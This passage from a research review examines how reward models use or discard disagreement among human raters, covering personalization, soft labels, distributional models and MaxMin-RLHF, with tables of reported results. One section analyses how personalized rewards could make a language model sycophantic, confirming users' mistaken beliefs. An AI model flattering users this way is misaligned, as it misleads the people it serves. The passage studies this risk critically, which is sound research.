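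Earlier results conflict. Orlikowski and colleagues report that Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite in 2023: attributes improved predictions, and identifiers made them worse than using the text alone. In Gordon and colleagues' work on jury learning, attributes alone reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81. They recorded even more attributes per rater and did not test new raters or separate unique profiles from common ones, so some of that reduction could come from recognizing individuals.

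### What a rater's own history adds

A rater's past judgments are a more promising source of information than their demographics, but how much they help depends on what the model predicts. Li and colleagues tested this on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used choices between chatbot answers, mostly from PRISM.

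| Study | What the model predicted | What each person supplied | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Toxicity, 0 to 4 | At least 20 ratings, plus attributes | Error of 0.90 | Error of 0.61 |
| Li and colleagues | Harm, 0 to 100 | 100 ratings | Error of 25.4 | Error of 19.6 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Moral verdicts | 5 past comments on similar conflicts | F1 of 56.0 | F1 of 62.6 |
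| Ryan and colleagues (PRISM) | Choice between two answers | About 22 pairs | 64.3% correct | 63.1% correct |

Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict the same person's ratings of 50 others. When it was shown the average ratings of all 100 people instead, it scored 25.4 (lower is better), hardly better than the 26.3 it scored with no ratings. Every general-purpose model they tried did better with the person's own ratings than with the averages. A written summary of the person's values, which GPT-4.1 had inferred from the ratings, helped less than the ratings themselves (23.3).

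PluriHarms also showed that traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Personal data still help so much because they include past ratings, which contain information that traits lack, starting with how strict the person is. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which just adding or subtracting a constant for each rater made a toxicity classifier far more accurate. Li and colleagues did not report how well such a constant would do on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects a person's views about particular harms.

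This matters for reward models because a constant in a rater's scores cancels out when that rater compares two answers. Personal data should therefore help less with predicting choices than with predicting ratings, and in the table they help less.

The Reddit results look weaker on closer inspection. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.4%, but about 70% of all verdicts favored the poster, so always guessing that verdict would have been right nearly as often. The F1 score is a better guide because it weights both verdicts equally. Henderson and colleagues also sorted the comments by what people revealed about themselves. Comments that disclosed demographics scored highest of the four types (58.6), ahead of attitudes (57.4), experiences (56.1) and relationships (56.0). But five comments chosen at random scored 58.1, so disclosing demographics made little difference. The most useful comments were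 about similar conflicts, and three-quarters of those fitted none of the four types, so people's judgments of similar cases were apparently more informative than what they disclosed about themselves.

### Reward models for individuals and hidden groups

The most direct way to personalize a reward model is to train a separate one for each person. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on another method, used this as a baseline for ten PRISM participants who had each supplied about 20 pairs. Accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 58.9%, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for random guessing. Twenty pairs are too few to fit a model with many parameters, which can memorize the pairs without learning the person's taste.

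Most newer methods therefore share what they learn across people. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few scoring functions that everyone shares:

reward for person *i* = *w*ᵢ₁ × score 1 + *w*ᵢ₂ × score 2 + …

Only the weights differ between people. Training searches for starting weights that need only a few small adjustments to suit a new person. Cai and colleagues report that this predicts preferences better than earlier methods. They also noticed that ordinary training fits people with unusual preferences poorly, because fitting the majority lowers the average error most, so they give extra importance to the people whom the model predicts worst. That could protect a minority, but it could also emphasize people who choose inconsistently and whom no model could predict.

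Ryan and colleagues compared three other methods on PRISM. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) condenses a person's choices into a short list of numbers, which it feeds to a shared reward model. PAL describes each person as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. These sets are in effect hidden groups, which PAL finds without demographic data. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) learns to predict new choices from a few earlier ones.

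| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | Not tested |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | Not tested |
| Ordinary reward model | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary reward model plus personas | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

The ordinary reward model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, beat all three personalized methods. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the ordinary model was trained on the full dataset and the others on a filtered part of it. The last two rows are a better test. Ryan and colleagues used a language model to write a description, or persona, of what each person likes, based on that person's choices. Giving these personas to the same reward model changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

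Examples of a person's past choices did improve accuracy when a language model judged the answers without being trained on the dataset. Llama 70B's accuracy was 57.8% with those examples, 53.9% with the person's demographics instead, and 54.4% with neither.

All these figures are low partly because the task is hard and people are inconsistent. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five model judges tended to disagree. In the retest, ChatGPT users repeated 68% of their choices. Someone who picks their favored answer 80% of the time would repeat choices at the same rate, and nobody could predict more than 80% of that person's choices. The evidence is also narrow. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identifiers, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several answers to each prompt. Ryan and colleagues note that companies could collect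 hundreds of conversations per person, far more than any academic dataset contains.

Having few labels per person particularly hurts minorities. Suppose a method has discovered the two groups in the 80/20 example and must place each new user in the more probable one. Before it sees any choices, the odds favor the majority by four to one. Each relevant choice then shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3 one way or the other. After five relevant choices, the method would wrongly place 47% of minority users in the majority group, but only 3% of majority users in the minority group. After twenty relevant choices, the error rates would be 5% and 2%. A PRISM participant supplies about twenty choices in total, and many of those would not be relevant to the taste in question.

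### Does better prediction mean less bias?

These studies measured how well a model predicts people's judgments. None of them trained reward models on a skewed pool of raters, with and without information about those raters, and then compared the scores with those of a representative population. Predicting someone's judgment well can reduce bias only if the developer then gives that judgment appropriate influence. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted Black and Asian raters almost equally well, but a developer could still fill all twelve jury seats with White men. Xu and Jurgens (2026) reviewed more than 110 works on modelling disagreement in *Beyond Consensus* and found the same gap in the field's fairness tests, most of which report differences between groups without defining a fair outcome.

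Personalization seems to avoid the question by scoring responses separately for each user. In the 80/20 example, this would work well for tone. With accurate personal scores and an optimization strength of 4, users in the majority would get A 97% of the time and users in the minority would get B 97% of the time, so the make-up of the original pool would hardly matter.

The same accuracy is harmful when people prefer something false. Ryan and colleagues warn that a personalized model will learn to tell users what they most want to hear, which would worsen sycophancy, though they did not measure this. The earlier formulas show how this could happen. Suppose a fifth of users prefer an answer that endorses their mistaken belief 80% of the time, and the rest prefer it 40% of the time. The pooled preference is then 48%. With pooled scores and a strength of 4, a language model that at first agreed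 half the time would agree with everyone's mistakes 42% of the time. With personal scores, it would agree with the first group more than 99% of the time and with the others about 17% of the time. Agreement would fall on average, but the model would almost never correct the people who most liked having their mistakes confirmed.

Reweighting would not solve this problem either if every group favored agreement to the same degree.

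A developer could limit the damage by personalizing only the judgment-heavy items in a rubric. If users asked when Swiss women got the vote, they would all get the year in the historical record, but whether the answer included a joke about the Swiss would depend on each user's taste. Someone would still have to decide which items are matters of taste. That is easy for tone but harder for harm, because a user's preference may conflict with the interests of people who never see the conversation.

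## Does keeping disagreement in the labels reduce bias?

Personalizing a model requires data on each user, and reweighting requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. A developer who has neither kind of information can still keep the minority's labels instead of discarding them by majority vote.

### Five ways to combine labels

Suppose four raters compare the two answers about the Swiss vote and also score the tone of B, the answer with the joke, from 1 to 5. Three give it a 5 and prefer B, while the fourth gives it a 1 and prefers A.

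| Method | What the developer trains on |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label: B is better |
| Averaging | One score for B's tone: 4 |
| Every label separately | Four labels: three for B and one for A |
| Soft label | One label: B is better with probability 0.75 |
| Predicted distribution | All four scores, from which the model learns an average and a spread |

A majority vote discards the fourth rater's label. Averaging keeps some of that rater's influence, but the average would be the same if all four raters had given B a 4. The other three methods keep the disagreement. Voting theory offers further options, such as rules that return several winning labels, but *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that these often require more information from each rater than a single choice.

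Soft labels need a small change to the training formula. Training adjusts a reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. If *s* is the share of raters who chose B, and *p* is the probability of that choice under the Bradley-Terry formula, then the soft-label loss for the pair is

loss = −[*s* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

The loss is smallest when *p* equals *s*. For the four raters above, *s* is 0.75 and the best score gap is ln(3), or about 1.10. A majority label sets *s* to 1. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the other training pairs and the limits of the training process keep the gap from growing.

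Training on every label separately gives nearly the same result. If *k* of *m* raters chose B, their separate losses add up to

−[*k* × ln(*p*) + (*m* − *k*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

Since *s* is *k*/*m*, this is *m* times the soft-label loss. If every pair has the same number of raters, *m* is constant and doesn't affect which scores fit best. Otherwise, pairs with more raters count for more. In HelpSteer2, for example, Nvidia brought in two extra raters when the first three gave widely different ratings, so training on every label would give some disputed answers five-thirds the weight of an answer with three raters.

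### Can a reward model learn which pairs divide people?

In theory, a reward model trained on all the labels should give nearly equal scores to two answers that split the raters evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either majority labels or every label, then measured how strongly each model favored one answer over the other in about 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability the models gave to the answer they favored.

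| How the raters judged the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverged, with a significant preference on each side | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

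Training on every label lowered the models' confidence by similar amounts whether the raters had agreed or disagreed. On MultiPref, both models were most confident about the pairs on which raters disagreed most sharply.

A reward model's only input is the text of a new pair, so it has to predict disagreement from that text. The models could partly do this for ties, perhaps because tied answers often resemble each other. But the answers in a divisive pair may differ greatly, for instance in length, and a model that has learned that most people like long answers will score them far apart.

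Part of the problem is that four raters are too few to reliably identify divisive pairs. If 75% of all raters would prefer B, four random raters would still all agree 32% of the time. Some pairs in the first row of the table probably belong with the diverging ones, so even a perfect model would not separate the rows completely.

Zhang and colleagues then tried reward models that predict a distribution. One version gives each answer an average reward and a variance. A difference of less than 0.5 between two answers' rewards counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted mix of these three outcomes matches the raters' labels. A second version, for HelpSteer2, predicts how many raters would give each of the five helpfulness scores.

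The team compared the models using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the earlier study of rater groups. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a pair that significantly divided the raters as more divisive than a pair that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For the standard models, the team treated a small score gap as a sign of divisiveness.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
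| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | Not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved on the standard ones by about 0.16 on each dataset, and the version with an average and a variance predicted the raters' choices about as accurately as the standard models did. But a score of 0.615 still indicates weak detection. Suppose 15% of pairs are divisive, and the model's divisiveness scores follow bell curves of equal width for divisive and other pairs. A developer who flagged the highest-scoring fifth of pairs would catch only about 31% of the divisive ones, and roughly three-quarters of the flagged pairs would not be divisive.

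The detector may work better on whole prompts. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and another eight were ambiguous. The team didn't read a random sample for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the ranking helped.

### Soft labels, margins and variance in practice

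An earlier method adjusts the Bradley-Terry loss by adding a margin. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama-3 70B vote ten times on each training pair and calculated

margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. Training requires the chosen answer's score to beat the rejected one's by that much more. This widens the score gap on pairs where the votes agree, but doesn't narrow it on divisive pairs. If 70% of raters prefer A and the model's votes split seven to three, the best-fitting gap rises from 0.85 to 1.04, equivalent to a 74% preference for A.

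On 106 prompts with more than one good answer, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public opinion from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 prompts with one correct answer, it made almost no difference. The evidence is indirect because a language model supplied the votes, and three people made the estimates by guessing how many people out of ten would prefer each answer.

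Plain soft labels have had mixed results. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared them with majority labels on several datasets. With MultiPref, soft labels gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but higher accuracy on PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%). With HelpSteer3, they did slightly better on both benchmarks. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried a similar approach and found a statistically insignificant drop of 0.4 points on RewardBench 2.

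Soft labels made the predicted probabilities more realistic on PPE-P. Fang and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%, while the model trained on soft labels scored 0.236. During reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on majority labels, the quality of the language model's answers declined rapidly, as scored by a separate reward model. Quality held up better with the reward model trained on soft labels.

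Predicting a variance makes it impossible to determine the scale of the rewards from comparisons alone. If two answers have average rewards of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, people should prefer the first 76% of the time. Averages of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2 imply the same preference. Fang and colleagues also found that averages and spreads learned from comparisons alone were strongly correlated, which suggests that the spread was partly a second measure of quality.

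Their solution is to record whether each answer clears a low and a high quality threshold. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing a threshold of −1 and a 16% chance of clearing a threshold of 1, its average must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. With these extra labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose to between 78% and 82% for models trained on MultiPref. But the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models, not from raters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about quality that those models added, and the estimated spread may not reflect how much people disagree.

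### Which method reduced toxicity most?

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in the toxicity ratings from their survey. They trained the same seven language models with each method, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table's second column gives the number of ratings or combined labels implied by the survey's totals.

| Method | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
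|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that preserving disagreement was 53% more effective than majority voting. But the training sets in this comparison differed in size, unlike those in the comparison of social groups. The extended version of the paper notes that full consensus "results in fewer examples". Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, so requiring full consensus probably removed most of the data, which could explain why it performed poorly.

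Using only one rater's rating per answer keeps the pool's mix of opinions if the rater is chosen at random. For example, a minority that supplies 20% of the ratings still supplies about 20% of them afterwards. But this method did much worse than using every rating, so some of the advantage of using every rating must come from having more labels, or less noisy ones.

Majority voting was also at an unusual disadvantage because, with five rating levels and about three raters per answer, there was often no single most common rating. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so majority voting was often the same as picking one rater, which may be why the two methods had similar results.

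Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, with a third as many labels. Because an average hides whether raters agreed, this suggests that the models didn't need to see the disagreement. They may have benefited mainly from a less noisy estimate of each answer's toxicity. In the same survey, a five-point scale reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no version did (−0.242 against −0.198), which gives some support for keeping finer distinctions. However, the yes-or-no version also left out the neutral ratings.

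Lower toxicity does not necessarily mean less bias transfer, because a method that exaggerated the views of the strictest raters could lower toxicity the most and also be the most biased. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of toxicity to every model, so the experiment shows which method changed the models most by that standard. To measure bias, Ali and colleagues would have needed to compare the trained models with the judgments of a target population.

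Bias can remain even when developers keep all the disagreement in the labels. Ali and colleagues kept every rating when they compared social groups, but the models trained on women's ratings were still slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. Repeating the comparison with majority labels would show whether voting makes the difference larger.

### A skewed pool stays skewed

In the 80/20 example, majority votes of three raters produced a score gap of 0.74. Keeping every label reduces the gap to 0.49, but the correct gap is 0. After optimization at a strength of 4, the language model would still give A 88% of the time, compared with 95% under majority voting and 50% with a representative pool.

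Collecting more labels for each pair makes majority voting worse here. With five raters per pair, A would win about 72% of the majority votes, the gap would be 0.93, and the trained model would give A about 98% of the time. With soft labels, A's average share would stay at about 62%, the pool's actual preference.

Keeping disagreement in the labels also doesn't remove biases that all groups share. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief, soft labels will train the reward model to reproduce that preference. With majority votes of three raters, about 65% of labels would favor that answer.

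Keeping each rater's label and group does let a developer correct the skew later by reweighting. A majority label doesn't contain this information, and neither does a soft label, since 62% for A could come from two groups that disagree or from one group in which everyone slightly favors A. Developers who want this option should store the original labels even if they train on a summary of them.

### Choosing an answer when people disagree

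Even a perfect prediction of who would like which answer doesn't determine what the language model should write. If the developer trains the model on the average reward, most of the information about disagreement goes unused. Alternatives include protecting the worst-off group, penalizing variance and allowing several answers.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed the first approach. They begin with a proof that a single reward model trained on pooled labels must fail some groups. For each group, they define an alignment gap, which is how much lower the group's own reward is under the pooled model than under a model trained only for that group. Under their assumptions,

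alignment gap ≥ constant × distinctiveness × (1 − group's share) / penalty²

Distinctiveness measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of other groups, and the penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The minimum gap rises as the group's share of the labels falls. The share alone has a moderate effect, since reducing it from half to a tenth raises the minimum by a factor of 1.8. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but any single model will disappoint someone when groups want opposite things, and a different rule can only change who is disappointed and by how much.

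Their method first sorts raters into groups without using demographic data. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats the process until the groups stop changing. Next, the method trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and shifting the language model towards what that group prefers.

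In the 80/20 example, the majority's scores for A and B could be 0.42 and −0.42, and the minority's scores the reverse. If the language model gives each answer half the time, both groups get an average reward of 0. Any other mix would put one group below 0, so the method produces an even split regardless of each group's share of the pool. It would also favor a third answer that both groups liked moderately. The method removes the effect of pool skew without needing target shares, as long as the pool contains enough raters from each group to learn their preferences.

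However, it relies on comparing rewards between groups, and preference data don't provide a common scale. Adding 1 to all the minority's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged. But the minority's average reward would then always be at least 0.58 and the majority's at most 0.42, so the majority would always count as worse off and the method would push the language model towards A. A developer has to choose a common scale, and that choice can determine the result.

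Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with raters simulated by GPT-4, divided into two groups with different tastes. They also trained ordinary reward models on mixtures of the two groups' labels. The table shows how often those reward models predicted each group's choices, and how often the language models trained with them beat the original model by each group's standards.

| Training | Reward model's accuracy, group 1 | Reward model's accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
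|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | Not given | Not given | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The reward models became worse than guessing for group 2 as its share shrank, which fits the theory. MaxMin's advantage is less certain because the win rates come from only 50 prompts, so each could easily be off by more than ten points. The paper also describes the raters used to learn MaxMin's groups as evenly divided, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 mixture. In that comparison, MaxMin's advantage for the second group was 8 points, and in two other pairs of groups it was 2 and 3 points.

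Later work has done more to explain the method than to confirm that it works. *MPO* (2025) shows that protecting the worst-off group is equivalent to averaging the groups' rewards using the least favorable weights. In the 80/20 example, those weights are equal, so the method gives the same result as reweighting the groups to equal shares. *MPO* also notes that the method has practical limitations. Zhang and colleagues note that this and similar studies simulated disagreement by choosing in advance which features people disagree about and how often. Real raters may not divide so neatly, since much of the disagreement in Ali and colleagues' survey was within demographic groups.

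Penalizing variance doesn't require groups. Fang and colleagues score each answer by a low percentile of its predicted reward instead of the average. For the tenth percentile, the score is the average minus 1.28 standard deviations. When they used their reward model to choose the best of several answers to each of 500 prompts, lower percentiles led to choices that another reward model scored higher. This doesn't show that fewer people disliked the chosen answers.

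Lowering an answer's score when raters disagree makes sense for harm, where a serious objection from a few people may matter more than mild approval from many. It can go wrong on matters of taste. Suppose everyone gives a plain answer 5 out of 10, while a joke gets 5 from 80% of people and 10 from the rest. Everyone rates the joke at least as high as the plain answer. But the joke's average is 6 and its standard deviation is 2, so its penalized score is about 3.4, below the plain answer's 5. The formula penalizes unusually high scores as if they implied equally low ones. Over many prompts, it could remove the answers that minorities like most.

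A developer can also avoid choosing a single winner. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward models on the shares of raters who preferred each answer. A developer could train a language model with each reward model and assign users to the language models at random. If 62% of the reward models favored A, then with strong optimization users would get A about 62% of the time instead of 88%. This would avoid exaggerating the majority's preference. However, it would reproduce any skew in the rater pool, and many users would still get the answer they liked less.

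A model can respond to an ambiguous request by asking what the user meant or by covering several interpretations, but current evaluation methods may discourage asking. When Zhang and colleagues had a language-model judge grade both kinds of response out of 10, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In the WildBench prompts they read, the judge also preferred compliance whenever some models complied and others refused. A developer who kept all the human disagreement in the labels could therefore still lose it by using a judge like this to select models.

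### Careless and unstable answers

One objection to keeping every label is that some are random mistakes, such as misread dates, many of which a majority vote would correct. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels don't express preferences at all.

Random mistakes do less damage than this suggests. Suppose a fifth of the labels are coin flips. A 90% preference for the right date then becomes 82%. The score gap in its favor shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but after optimization at a strength of 4, the language model would still give the right date 99.8% of the time. Raters who waver because their preference is weak are even less of a problem, since over many labels their choices reflect that weak preference.

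Systematic mistakes are more serious, and majority voting doesn't reliably remove them either. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people who don't read the answers and always choose the longer one. If everyone else is evenly divided, the longer answer gets 60% of the labels, and taking the majority of three labels raises this to 65%.

Careless labels matter more when a developer uses the disagreement itself to make decisions. A variance penalty could reject a good answer just because some raters weren't paying attention. Chakraborty and colleagues' method could group together the raters who always choose the longer answer and protect that habit as if it were a real preference.

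Developers should therefore check the quality of the labels before deciding how to combine them. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too quickly, and then kept every rating from the rest. These checks don't depend on what other raters thought. Nvidia's practice of removing raters who often disagreed with the others is riskier, because it can remove careful people with unusual views. Filtering by consistency can also skew the pool. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues' measure removed lenient raters more often than strict ones. Developers can check for this by comparing the average ratings and backgrounds of the people they removed with those of the people they kept.
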